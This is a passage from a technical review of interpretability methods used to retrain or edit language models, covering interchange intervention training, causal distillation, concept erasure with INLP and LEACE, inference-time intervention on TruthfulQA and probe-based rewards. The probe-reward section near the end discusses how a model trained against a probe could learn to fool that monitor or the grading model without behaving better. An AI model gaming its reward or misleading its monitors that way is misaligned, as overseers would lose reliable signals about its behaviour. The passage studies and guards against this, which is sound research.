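The results on novel size are the best evidence for IIT. Multi-task training did no better than standard training, while IIT raised accuracy by 24 points and combining IIT with multi-task training raised it by 33. These gains are large compared with the reported variation of about 4 to 8 points for the first three methods. On novel colour and novel length, IIT and multi-task training performed too similarly to tell which was better.

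A swap can create a combination that is missing from the commands. If the researcher copies "small" from a command about a small square into one about a big cylinder, the later layers have to find a small cylinder. This may be why IIT helped with size. Swapping one of the two distances can also put a target in the southwest, but IIT alone got only 0.26% of the sequences for such targets right.

The combination did better than either method alone on all four tests. A plausible explanation is that the classifier makes the variable easy to read from the chosen activations, and IIT then trains later layers to use it. If the horizontal distance isn't already in its half of the vector, copying that half can't transfer it.

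The best network still got the action sequence wrong in about 85% of novel directions and 74% of novel lengths. On novel length, it also matched the high-level model on only 8.49% of swaps, so its better performance is weak evidence that it had learned to work like that model. The ReaSCAN experiments also didn't test data augmentation, even though it performed almost as well as IIT on MNIST-PVR and the high-level model could easily have labelled new commands about small cylinders.

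### The same answers with a different structure

The third task used MQNLI, the dataset of sentence pairs such as the one about bakers and stale bread. Swaps had shown that BERT only partially computed some of the relations between matching phrases. The researchers expected BERT to solve the task perfectly if they taught it to represent one of these relations fully.

They chose the relation between the two verb phrases, including their objects, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eat some bread". They aligned this relation with the vector at the verb of the first sentence and tried six layers. They paired each of 50,000 base sentences with 20 sources, which made a million pairs. They tried to ensure that half of these sources would change the correct answer, because a swap that leaves the answer the same does less to train the network to use the relation.

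When the relation was aligned at layer 6 or later, interchange intervention training (IIT) brought both accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) close to 100%. BERT's earlier accuracy was 88.50%. Unlike the earlier training, IIT used only whole sentences as inputs, although the high-level model's targets still provided information about the verb phrases.

Data augmentation also brought accuracy close to 100%. It replaced the verb phrases in one example with those from another, which removed the gap between training and test sentences that had made the task difficult. But the resulting network's IIA remained very low. The two networks gave nearly the same answers, so IIT's distinct contribution on this task was to the network's internal structure.

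The low IIA shows only that the augmented network doesn't store this relation in this vector, which its training didn't require. The network may still have a systematic method. It may store the relation at another token or spread it across several, or it may solve the task by comparing different phrases. Distributed alignment search would be a fairer way to compare the two networks. IIT does have a practical advantage, because the developer chooses where the relation should be stored and so knows where to look.

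Training a network to match a causal model can also worsen its ordinary performance. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) used a related approach to train language models to introspect on the activations of individual neurons. In tests on different input lengths, the method did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when there was no intervention on the model, but better when there was.

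### Finding the right model and the right place

IIT requires more from the researcher than ordinary training does. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that the researcher has to supply the causal model or the alignment hypothesis. The method provides no way to check whether either is correct.

The results on all three tasks depended on which activations the researchers aligned with the causal model's variables. On MNIST-PVR, they had to align each digit with the activations directly above its part of the image, and layers near the output didn't work. On MQNLI, aligning with the earliest layers gave lower accuracy. On ReaSCAN, the way they paired inputs also affected performance, but they left studying that effect to future work. A developer with a new task would probably have to train several networks to find an alignment that works.

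A wrong causal model may be harder to notice, because IIT trains the network to copy the model's mistakes. Esponera and Cinà (2025) ran into a version of this problem in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction*, where they used IIT to train a small network that might eventually run on an insulin pump. The network was meant to predict the blood glucose of people with type 1 diabetes up to two hours after breakfast. The causal model was a simulator with 13 variables, such as the amount of insulin in the liver. To fit it to their network, they collapsed its time steps into one and removed the terms that created two feedback loops.

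With the simplified simulator, IIT gave lower average errors than standard training at 30, 45, 60 and 120 minutes. But the results of individual runs overlapped, and Esponera and Cinà had too few runs to test for statistical significance. The simplified simulator also supplied the correct answers for this test, so reproducing its simplifications counted as correct. When Esponera and Cinà used the original simulator, none of the four network designs improved on every measure at every time.

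IIT showed which parts of the simulator the network had learned least well. Its loss is a sum over variables, so the researchers could compare the variables directly, which ordinary test errors would not have allowed. The highest losses were for glucose in the blood, in the tissues and under the skin.

The 2022 tasks were synthetic, and the researchers knew exactly how to compute every answer, so they avoided the problem of a wrong causal model. On ReaSCAN and MQNLI, the high-level model already solves the whole task, so the network is needed only as an experiment. MNIST-PVR is closer to a realistic use. Its high-level model specifies how to follow the pointer but takes the digits from existing labels, so the network still has to learn to recognise handwriting. Most of what people want from language models is like recognising handwriting, because nobody can write down a full procedure for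 it. In his 2022 talk, Potts listed as an open question whether IIT could work with an approximate causal model that applies to only some examples.

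## Intervention training when the causal model is partial or missing

Interchange intervention training (IIT) needs a target output for every swap, but for most language tasks nobody can write a program that supplies one. A group of researchers based mainly at Stanford has instead tried to get the targets from a larger network, from a program that handles only spelling, and from pairs of restaurant reviews that differ in one respect.

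### A larger network supplies the targets

In distillation, developers train a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a large one, the teacher, so that they have a model that takes less compute to run. DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, was trained on three losses at once, for predicting hidden words, matching the teacher's probabilities for those words, and matching the direction of the teacher's final-layer vectors.

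Matching vectors directly forces the student to copy everything in them, including information the teacher never uses. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2022) added a loss based on how the vectors affect the output. It made corresponding vector swaps in both networks and trained the student to match the teacher's output afterwards.

One illustration uses "I ate some ___" as the base and "The water ___ solid" as the source. The researcher copies the middle-layer vectors for "water" into the position of "ate". After this change, the teacher fills the blank with "pizza" and the student with "salad", so gradient descent moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This training doesn't require knowing what the vectors represent or which word should fill the blank after the change.

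In causal abstraction, the student would be the high-level model because it is the simpler network. The high-level model supplies the targets in ordinary interchange intervention training (IIT), but here they come from the teacher, which is the more complicated network.

The researchers still had to decide which student layers corresponded to which teacher layers. In the fullest alignment, they paired every student layer with a block of consecutive teacher layers. At each training step, they picked one student layer at random and swapped the representations at about 30% of the token positions. The teacher was the 12-layer BERT, and the training text had about 100 million tokens.

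The table compares this alignment with ordinary distillation on the same text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words, so lower is better. GLUE is a collection of language-understanding tasks. CoNLL-2003 tests whether a model can find names in text, and SQuAD tests whether it can find a question's answer in a passage.

| Student | Training | Perplexity | GLUE | CoNLL-2003 (F1) | SQuAD (F1) |
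|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | Ordinary distillation | 15.69 | 75.80 | 92.12 | 79.99 |
| 6 layers | With swaps | 13.59 | 76.67 | 92.35 | 81.33 |
| 3 layers | Ordinary distillation | 29.51 | 67.42 | 88.89 | 68.38 |
| 3 layers | With swaps | 24.85 | 69.36 | 89.67 | 70.50 |

Swaps helped on every measure, though not by much on the language tasks. The best six-layer variant, which also matched the teacher's final-layer vectors after each swap, reached a perplexity of 13.45 and a GLUE score of 77.14, which is 1.34 points above ordinary distillation. (The paper gives this as 1.77%, relative to the baseline score.) The improvement in perplexity is more convincing for the three-layer student, because its baseline had a standard deviation of only 0.32, compared with 1.51 across three runs for the six-layer baseline.

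Nearly two thirds of the three-layer student's gain in average GLUE score came from one of the eight tasks, rating how similar two sentences are. Its score on that task rose from 56.33 to 66.15.

Wu and colleagues' method keeps 97% of the original DistilBERT's GLUE score with 97% less training text, but ordinary distillation on the same text already keeps 95%.

It's less clear why the swaps helped. The paper concludes that the richest alignment gave the largest gains. This holds for perplexity, but on GLUE the six-layer students scored between 76.67 and 76.80 whether the researchers aligned one layer, two or all of them. Perhaps the exact correspondence between layers matters little, and the student improves mainly because it trains on the teacher's outputs for many new, artificial problems. Training a student with deliberately mismatched layers would help settle this, but the paper doesn't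 include that test or report how closely the students matched the teacher's responses to swaps on new sentences.

### A program that only knows about letters

Most language models process text as subword tokens, which are often whole words, rather than as individual letters. Nothing in the token for "kitten" shows that it contains two t's. Although we can't write a program that models all of English, we can easily write one that handles letters. *Inducing Character-level Structure in Subword-based Language Models with Type-level Interchange Intervention Training* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) uses such programs to teach a network which letters its tokens contain.

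To reverse a string, the program stores each letter in its own variable and outputs the letters in the opposite order. Suppose the base is "abc" and the source is "def". Copying the source's first letter into the base's third variable turns "abc" into "abd", so the target output is "dba".

This swap moves a letter from first place to third, which is allowed because the variables are typed, as with the handwritten digits in MNIST-PVR. If every swap kept letters in the same position, the network could learn a separate code for "d" in each position. Swapping across positions pushes it towards one code that works in all of them.

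Huang and colleagues used T5-small, a Google language model with 512 numbers in each vector. In the first layer of the part that reads the input, they reserved 16 numbers for each letter of a token, up to 16 letters. That leaves 256 numbers for other information, such as the token's meaning. Some tasks, such as unscrambling "tkneti" into "kitten", need more than letters, so the programs for those tasks also use a list of English words.

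They then tested tokens absent from the training inputs. IIT had given each letter a consistent code, so they could average the 16 numbers for each letter over 2,000 training examples. To process an unseen token, they put familiar tokens in its place and overwrote the letter slots with the averages for the unseen token's letters.

The table shows the percentage of correct outputs. ByT5 is a related model that reads and writes text in bytes, which for plain English means one character at a time.

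| Task | T5, seen tokens | T5 with IIT, seen tokens | T5, unseen tokens | T5 with IIT, unseen tokens | ByT5, unseen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 49.29 | 59.72 | 0.25 | 28.01 | 99.09 |
| Unit conversion | 86.84 | 95.02 | 65.00 | 67.65 | 84.39 |
| Unscrambling | 97.80 | 98.97 | 2.91 | 72.63 | 74.71 |
| Spelling correction | 69.29 | 77.02 | 63.21 | 63.91 | 80.08 |

IIT improved every score, but the gains on unseen tokens range from under 1 point to almost 70. Those gains come from both the training and the substituted averages. Ordinary T5 couldn't use the substituted averages because it has no letter slots to overwrite.

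ByT5 is the better choice on all four tasks for a developer who cares only about unseen tokens. T5 struggled with reversal partly because it also had to write its answer in subword tokens. When it wrote one character at a time instead, IIT raised its accuracy on unseen tokens from 5.73% to 87.72%.

The case for IIT is stronger when a task needs both spelling and meaning. The typo "actuall" should become "actual" in "the actuall name" but "actually" in "was actuall happy". On errors like this, where only the context determines the correction, IIT raised T5's accuracy from 36.59% to 46.55%. ByT5 got 33.66%, and the best model with character inputs got 45.26%. But GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, got 78.40% from a prompt alone, so even in 2022 a much larger model was more likely to be accurate on this task than a better-organised small one.

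### Bad lobster and the original classifier

Letters follow rules, but nobody can write down how a concept such as food quality in a restaurant review should affect a sentiment classifier's output. People can instead rewrite the review as if the food had been bad, and researchers can then run the classifier on the new version.

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) collected such rewrites in *CEBaB*. They started with 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable and paid crowdworkers to change the verdict on the food, service, ambiance or noise while keeping everything else the same, which gave 15,089 texts in total. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" gets four stars out of five, and changing "excellent lobster" to "terrible lobster" lowers the rating to two.

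The dataset tests explanation methods by asking them to predict how a classifier's output will change. If N is the classifier, x the original review and x′ the rewritten one, the error is the average over all pairs of

distance( N(x′) − N(x), predicted change )

Abraham and colleagues found that most published methods did no better than a simple baseline, which used another real review with the right combination of verdicts in place of the rewrite.

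In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) used IIT to make better predictions. They began with a copy of the classifier, the proxy, and reserved part of one of its vectors for each of the four concepts. In BERT, each part had 192 of the vector's 768 numbers.

To train the food slot on the lobster review, they ran the proxy on the original text but copied in the food slot from some other review that complained about the food. The target was the original classifier's output on the rewritten review:

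Loss( N(x′), proxy's output on x with the food slot from the other review )

The other review might describe a different restaurant with friendly staff and loud music. Since the target changes only the food, the proxy has to learn to put information about food in that slot and keep other information out. The researchers also trained the proxy to match the classifier on unchanged reviews, and trained a small classifier to read each concept from its slot. Once trained, the proxy can make a prediction without a rewritten review.

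A second kind of proxy, included for comparison, used no swaps. It received the original review plus a special token meaning, for instance, "the food becomes negative", and learned to produce the same target. A third method had GPT-3 rewrite the review, then ran the classifier on the result.

Human rewrites are expensive, so the researchers also tried pairing each review with an existing one that had the same verdicts except for one concept. In each cell with two numbers, the first is the error with human rewrites and the second is the error with these matched reviews:

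| Classifier | Best earlier method | GPT-3 rewrites | Proxy with a special token | Proxy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.45 / 0.71 | 0.45 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.60 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.48 / 0.74 | 0.46 / 0.66 | 0.47 / 0.67 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.43 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.55 | 0.41 / 0.51 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.52 / 0.66 | 0.54 / 0.64 |

Both proxies easily beat the earlier methods, but those methods had not used rewritten reviews in training. Comparing the two proxies with each other is fairer, because they used the same network and the same pairs of reviews. The proxy with a special token did about as well as the proxy with swaps, so good rewrites mattered much more than swaps for predicting the original classifier's behaviour.

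The proxy with swaps may also have had a small advantage. Wu and colleagues compared different layers and slot sizes on the test set and used the best ones for their other results, so the proxy's measured errors are probably slightly lower than they would be on new reviews.

A proxy's explanation may also be wrong about the original classifier, because the proxy is a separate network and can predict the classifier's outputs correctly while computing them differently. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest deploying the proxy itself. With human rewrites, its F1 score on the sentiment task was 0.69 for BERT, against 0.70 for the original classifier. The proxy scored slightly higher than the original for RoBERTa and GPT-2, and slightly lower for the LSTM.

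When the proxies predicted their own behaviour after training on matched reviews, swaps gave lower error than the special token. The error was 0.41 with swaps and 0.55 with the token for GPT-2, and 0.41 and 0.66 for the LSTM. The gap was much smaller for RoBERTa, and it was small for every classifier after training on human rewrites.

The slots also make attribution more specific. Wu and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a review that complained about loud music but praised the waiters and the pasta, counting only the gradients that passed through one slot at a time. "Loud" had the strongest negative score through the noise slot, and "friendly" and "waiter" had strong positive scores through the service slot. The original classifier and a proxy trained without swaps didn't show this pattern. "Delicious" also scored highly through the service slot, so the separation was imperfect,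 and this was a single example.

### Compression, accuracy or explanation

The three studies replace the full causal model in different ways, and each improved something different:

| Method | Where the target comes from | What researchers must still provide | Main improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal distillation | The teacher, after the same swap | A trained teacher and matching layers | A better small model |
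| Character-level IIT | A program for letters, sometimes with a word list | The program and a slot for each letter | Accuracy, especially on unseen tokens |
| Causal proxy models | The original classifier, on a rewritten or matched review | Concept labels, pairs of reviews and a slot for each concept | Predictions of what a concept change will do |

Causal distillation requires the least from the researcher because it works on unlabelled text. But it lacks the main attraction of causal abstraction, that each variable has a meaning someone chose in advance. The student's vectors may play the same role as the teacher's, but this won't help anyone understand the student unless they already understand the teacher. The letter and concept slots do have known meanings, but someone had to choose them, and they describe only a small part of what the network does.

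A target taken from another network can also be wrong. If the original classifier treats a complaint about noise as a complaint about food, an accurate proxy will learn to do the same. A researcher wants the proxy to copy this error if it is meant to explain the classifier, but not if it is meant to replace it.

### Has anyone scaled this up?

The largest networks trained with swaps in these three studies were about the size of BERT or the smallest GPT-2. Later applications have mostly used small models or been in other fields. InterpBench trained small transformers on known programs in 2024. In 2025, Esponera and Cinà listed it as the most recent use of IIT before their own network for predicting blood glucose, and described applications to real-world problems as limited. Researchers seem to have rarely, if ever, used IIT to retrain a large language model's weights.

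Researchers who use swaps in training on large models usually train something other than the model. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains a separate function that converts a model's activations into new coordinates. The method copies chosen coordinates from an input that has some feature into one that lacks it, then converts the result back into activations. Like distributed alignment search, it fits the alignment to the model, whereas IIT trains the model to match the alignment. Representation fine-tuning also leaves the original weights fixed and learns small edits to the activations.

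The extra computation may be one reason for this preference. An IIT step with the ordinary loss needs a full run on the base input, a run on the source input up to the swap, and a second run on the base input from the swap onwards. The two partial runs add up to one full run, so even an efficient implementation takes about twice the computation of ordinary training. This is manageable for BERT, where causal distillation took about nine hours on four A100 processors. A large model would need much more computation, and finding a good place for the swap may take several attempts. The proxy study tried six layers in each transformer, with a separate training run for each layer.

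Choosing where to intervene may be harder in a large model. *Seeing, Saying, but Not Using* (2026) reports a swap test, without any training, on a multimodal model with nine billion parameters. In one problem, the first step gave 2 and the second step added 3. In another, the first step gave 12. If a vector at some position held the result of the first step, copying it from the second problem into the first should have produced 15. The test covered eight layers and three token positions on 16 pairs of problems, and none of the 384 swaps gave the predicted answer.

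This doesn't show that IIT would fail on that model, because IIT can train a chosen vector to hold a value it didn't hold before. The model might also spread the intermediate result over several tokens, which swapping one token at a time would miss. But using IIT at one of those 24 places would mean reorganising the model's computation, which could take more training and put more of its other abilities at risk than refining a variable that was already there.

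## Using probes and attributions to change models

In Potts's grid, only intervention methods got a clear "yes" for leading to better models. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) complain in *Locate, Steer, and Improve* that surveys have mostly treated research on models' internal mechanisms as an observational science. But researchers have used probes to change models since at least 2018, and not only through multi-task training, which makes a variable easier for a probe to read. Some have also built attribution scores into the training loss.

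### Correcting a singular subject

In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) studied how an LSTM language model makes verbs agree with their subjects. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", for example, the verb has to match "estimate", with three words in between. The model gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one in 78.1% of 41 ordinary sentences and 70.7% of 369 nonsense variants with the same grammar.

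The researchers trained probes, which they called diagnostic classifiers, to predict from the activations whether the verb should be singular or plural. The probe on the upper layer's memory cell averaged 91% accuracy on sentences where the network chose the right verb, but only 65% where it chose the wrong one. In the sentences the network got wrong, the number information was often unreliable at the subject, before any distracting noun had appeared.

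They therefore stopped the network just after the subject, compared the probe's prediction with the correct number, and moved the activations slightly in the direction that reduced the probe's error. For a logistic probe with weights w and the usual loss, the step is

h ← h + η(y − p)w

Here h is the vector of activations, y is 1 for singular and 0 for plural, p is the probe's probability of singular, and η is the step size, which was 0.5. When the subject is singular, the activations move by 0.3w if p is 0.4, but by only 0.02w if p is 0.96.

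The network then processed the rest of the sentence as usual. In the example, its score for the wrong form, "suggest", fell from −5.70 to −6.44, while its score for "suggests" barely changed, so the right form now scored higher. Accuracy rose to 85.4% on ordinary sentences, a gain of three sentences, and to 75.6% on nonsense ones, a gain of 18.

Unlike the result for the unpenalised birth-year probe in Llama, this result suggests that the network uses what the probe found. The correction doesn't produce a better language model, because it requires knowing whether the subject of each test sentence is singular, and a developer who knew that could pick the verb directly.

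### Erasing a property and measuring the damage

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used probes to remove information from BERT's representations instead of correcting it. They erased properties such as parts of speech to test whether BERT uses them to predict words.

Their erasure method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It starts with a linear probe for the property. Let w be the probe's weight vector, scaled to length 1. The projection

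P = I − wwᵀ

subtracts the part of a representation that lies along w, so Ph = h − (w·h)w. For example, if w = (0.8, 0.6) and h = (1, 0), then w·h = 0.8 and Ph = (0.36, −0.48). The probe's score for the new vector is 0.8 × 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.48 = 0, and the same happens to every other vector, so this probe can no longer tell them apart.

A new probe may still be able to predict the property from the remaining directions. INLP therefore trains another probe, removes its direction too, and repeats until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class. If the property has many classes, each round removes a direction for every class.

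Elazar and colleagues erased six properties just before BERT's word-prediction layer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. They left the word BERT had to predict in its input, so its accuracy before any erasure was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction after erasure | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
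| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The probes could detect where phrases started and ended, but erasing this information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, but the phrase boundaries clearly show that probes can detect information that this part of the network didn't depend on. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have used it.

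The result for grammatical dependencies is less convincing. BERT's vectors have only 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions, even random ones, destroys nearly everything.

### What else the projection removes

INLP can remove the wrong thing as well as too much. In the example with two numbers, suppose the first holds the property and the second holds something that often accompanies it, such as the word's position in the sentence. The probe gives weight to both because both help it predict the property. The projection turned (1, 0) into (0.36, −0.48), which leaves some of the property in place and changes the second number from 0 to −0.48. If a second probe could still read the property, removing its direction as well would reduce both numbers to 0.

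Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it is hard to keep a probe from using features other than the concept's own. Even in a setting they made as favourable as possible for learning only the concept's features, the probe gave weight to others.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proposed *LEACE*, an erasure method that doesn't train a probe. They proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, on any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same average representation. Part of the reason is that a linear classifier's average score for a class equals its score for that class's average representation. LEACE makes the classes' average representations equal while changing the representations as little as possible in mean squared distance.

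Suppose there are two classes whose averages differ by a vector d. Let μ be the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix of the representations, which we assume has an inverse. The method then reduces to

LEACE(h) = h − d × [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ)] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d]

In a small example, vectors of two numbers have an overall average of zero, and the classes differ on average only in the first number. The first number has a variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. LEACE replaces the first number with the second, so (3, 1) becomes (1, 1). A linear classifier can't predict the class from the second number, but the second number is the best linear estimate of the first. The average squared change is 1. Setting the first number to zero would also hide the class from a linear classifier, but the average squared change would be 2.

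Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with both methods. The table gives word-prediction accuracy, which was 94.1% before any erasure:

| Property | INLP | Random control for INLP | LEACE | Random control for LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependencies | 8.7 | 4.7 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
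| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so the experiment couldn't show that the property mattered. LEACE removed at most 45 directions and did more damage than the random control every time. Mean projection, a simpler method based on class averages, also did more damage than the random control. BERT seems to use all three properties, but much less than INLP suggested. Erasing dependencies reduced performance by 85 points with INLP and 7 with LEACE.

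Belrose and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at every layer of larger models. Doing this with INLP would turn the output into gibberish. In LLaMA-7B, their erasure raised the average prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions had no visible effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so a researcher using only that method would have overestimated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

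LEACE avoids needless damage, but it can't separate a concept from whatever accompanies it. If past-tense sentences contain "yesterday" more often, then the difference between the class averages includes "yesterday". LEACE removes that too, because a linear classifier could otherwise use "yesterday" to guess the tense.

When developers use erasure to reduce bias, refitting the classifier afterwards can undo much of the improvement. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of short biographies, which a classifier used to predict each person's profession. The classifier's accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between its accuracy for women and for men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the researchers refitted the classifier to the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the improvement.

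LEACE makes the averages for women and men equal overall, but not necessarily within each profession. Suppose 80% of the women are nurses and 20% are surgeons, while the proportions for men are reversed. Suppose also that one number in the representation averages n for nurses and s for surgeons, regardless of gender. It then averages 0.8n + 0.2s for women and 0.2n + 0.8s for men. These are equal only if n = s, and then the number no longer helps a linear classifier tell nurses from surgeons. So if the averages for nurses and surgeons still differ after erasure, the averages for women and men must differ within at least one profession.

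*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proved this in general for a task and a concept that each have two classes. Its experiments used images, including chest X-rays in which patients with a collapsed lung were much more likely to have a chest tube. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. A version of LEACE that equalises the averages within each diagnosis recovered most of the accuracy lost under ordinary LEACE, but it leaves the overall link between tubes and diagnoses in place.

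Neither version stops nonlinear classifiers. If one class always has the value 0 and the other is split evenly between −1 and 1, both classes average 0, but the absolute value distinguishes them perfectly.

### Shifting attention heads towards true answers

Probes can also help choose where to edit a model as it generates text. Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) did this in *Inference-Time Intervention*, using LLaMA-7B and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, each of which gathers information from other token positions and produces a vector. The researchers trained a probe on each head's vector to distinguish true answers from false ones. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best reached 83.3% accuracy.

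They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. At every new token, they added the following to each head's vector:

α × σ × θ

θ is a direction of length 1 that points from false answers to true ones, σ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, and α sets the strength, here 15. The model's weights otherwise stay the same.

They also tried the method on Alpaca and on Vicuna, another instruction-following version of LLaMA. The first column of the table is the share of true answers multiplied by the share of informative ones, so a model can't score well by always answering "I have no comment". The last column is the error in predicting ordinary web text, where lower is better.

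| Model | True × informative (%) | True (%) | Error on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 | 31.6 | 2.16 |
| With fine-tuning | 36.1 | 47.1 | 2.10 |
| With the intervention | 43.5 | 49.1 | 2.48 |
| With example answers in the prompt | 49.5 | 49.5 | – |
| With both examples and the intervention | 51.4 | 53.5 | – |
| Alpaca | 32.5 | 32.7 | 2.56 |
| Alpaca with the intervention | 65.1 | 66.6 | 2.92 |
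| Vicuna | 51.5 | 55.6 | 2.63 |
| Vicuna with the intervention | 74.0 | 88.6 | 3.36 |

The intervention doubled Alpaca's score, but all three models became worse at predicting web text. Judging by its scores, Vicuna also gave a smaller share of informative answers, about 84% instead of 93%, so some of its extra truthfulness came from saying less. Another language model graded the answers, and a human check showed that it slightly overestimated their truthfulness.

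The same settings also helped LLaMA slightly on three other sets of questions. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, rose from 35.7% to 40.2%.

*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes requiring interpretability methods to beat standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning. The intervention beat fine-tuning on LLaMA but did worse than putting a few example answers in the prompt. Combining it with the examples gave a further two points.

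The probes were more useful for choosing heads than for choosing directions. Li and colleagues compared several directions on LLaMA, with the best strength for each:

| Direction | True × informative (%) |
|---|---|
| No intervention | 30.5 |
| Random | 31.2 |
| The probe's weights | 34.8 |
| From the average false answer to the average true one | 42.3 |

The LEACE example suggests why. The classes there differed only in the first number, so the difference between their averages was (1, 0). But the best linear way to read the class is to subtract the second number from the first, which gives a direction of (1, −1), because this cancels out variation that the two numbers share. Moving a vector along (1, −1) would also change the second number, where the classes don't differ. Even with the better direction, a successful edit doesn't by itself show that the model stores truthfulness in these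 heads.

### Rewarding a model with its own probes

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, receives a reward for each, and learns to produce more of those with high rewards. A program can check a sum, but checking whether a long answer is factual usually requires a person or a large model with web search. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, an interpretability company, used probes as a cheaper substitute. Their model was Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT.

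They first had Gemma write long answers to questions about subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims and checked them on the web. The researchers used the results to train two probes on Gemma's activations, one to find claims and the other to predict which were false. On held-out claims, the second probe had an AUROC of 0.94.

Whenever that probe flagged a claim, the researchers asked Gemma in a separate prompt to maintain, retract or correct it. Two more probes, trained to imitate Gemini's grades, scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was the probe's score multiplied by the original Gemma's ratings of whether the response was readable and on topic. Training lasted 360 steps.

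The trained system produced 58% fewer false claims than the original model, but most of that reduction depended on running the probes alongside the model and choosing the best of 32 responses to each flagged claim:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model made fewer false claims by itself | 10 |
| Inserting retractions and corrections made the rest of the answer more accurate | 35 |
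| Retractions and corrections resolved the flagged claims | 13 |

Using only the new weights would therefore give the 10% reduction. The untrained model, with the monitoring probes and inserted corrections, already achieved a reduction of about 31%. Training clearly added something, but much of the benefit came from using probes as monitors.

The 10% reduction looks like a real improvement. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks hardly changed, with the largest drop on MMLU, from 69.2 to 67.2. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini rated the trained model's answer better 50.9% of the time. But Gemini provided both the training labels and the final grades, so the model may partly have learned to write answers that Gemini grades highly. Prasad and colleagues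 checked samples by hand to guard against this.

Computing the rewards with probes for the first 300 steps cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The researchers also compared the probes with Gemma's grades of its own responses, using each to choose the best of 256 responses from the untrained model. The probes' choices were right nearly 15 percentage points more often. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about accuracy that was missing from its written grades.

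Training against a probe can make the probe unreliable, because the model may learn to score well on it without behaving any better. Prasad and colleagues tried to prevent this by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it processed each response. The trained model could then raise its reward only by changing its text, not by changing its own activations. It could still have learned to write text that misled the probe, but Gemini's grades kept improving during training, so this doesn't seem to have been a serious problem over 360 steps.

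Other researchers have tried probe rewards for different tasks. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a linear probe on a model with 1.7 billion parameters reached an F1 score of 0.805 after training on only 100 questions, and 0.834 after 1,000. But an accurate probe can still be a poor reward. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a probe to reward a model for generating useful training tasks. It points out that a probe may classify held-out tasks well and still give nearly the same score to every task the model currently produces, which leaves the model almost nothing to learn from.

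### Penalising attributions to the wrong inputs

Attribution scores can enter the training loss directly if the developer knows that some inputs shouldn't matter. The loss is then

task loss + λ × Σᵢ Mᵢ × (attribution of input i)²

M is 1 for forbidden inputs and 0 for all others, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez introduced a gradient-based version in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017).

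Consider a classifier for toxic comments. Many toxic comments in its training data may use the word "gay" as an insult, so the classifier may also flag "I am a gay man". Suppose it adds b to its toxicity score whenever the word appears, and the task loss, ½(b − 2)², is lowest at b = 2. Integrated gradients, with the word's absence as the baseline, gives the word a score of b. The total loss is ½(b − 2)² + λb², which is lowest at

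b = 2 / (1 + 2λ)

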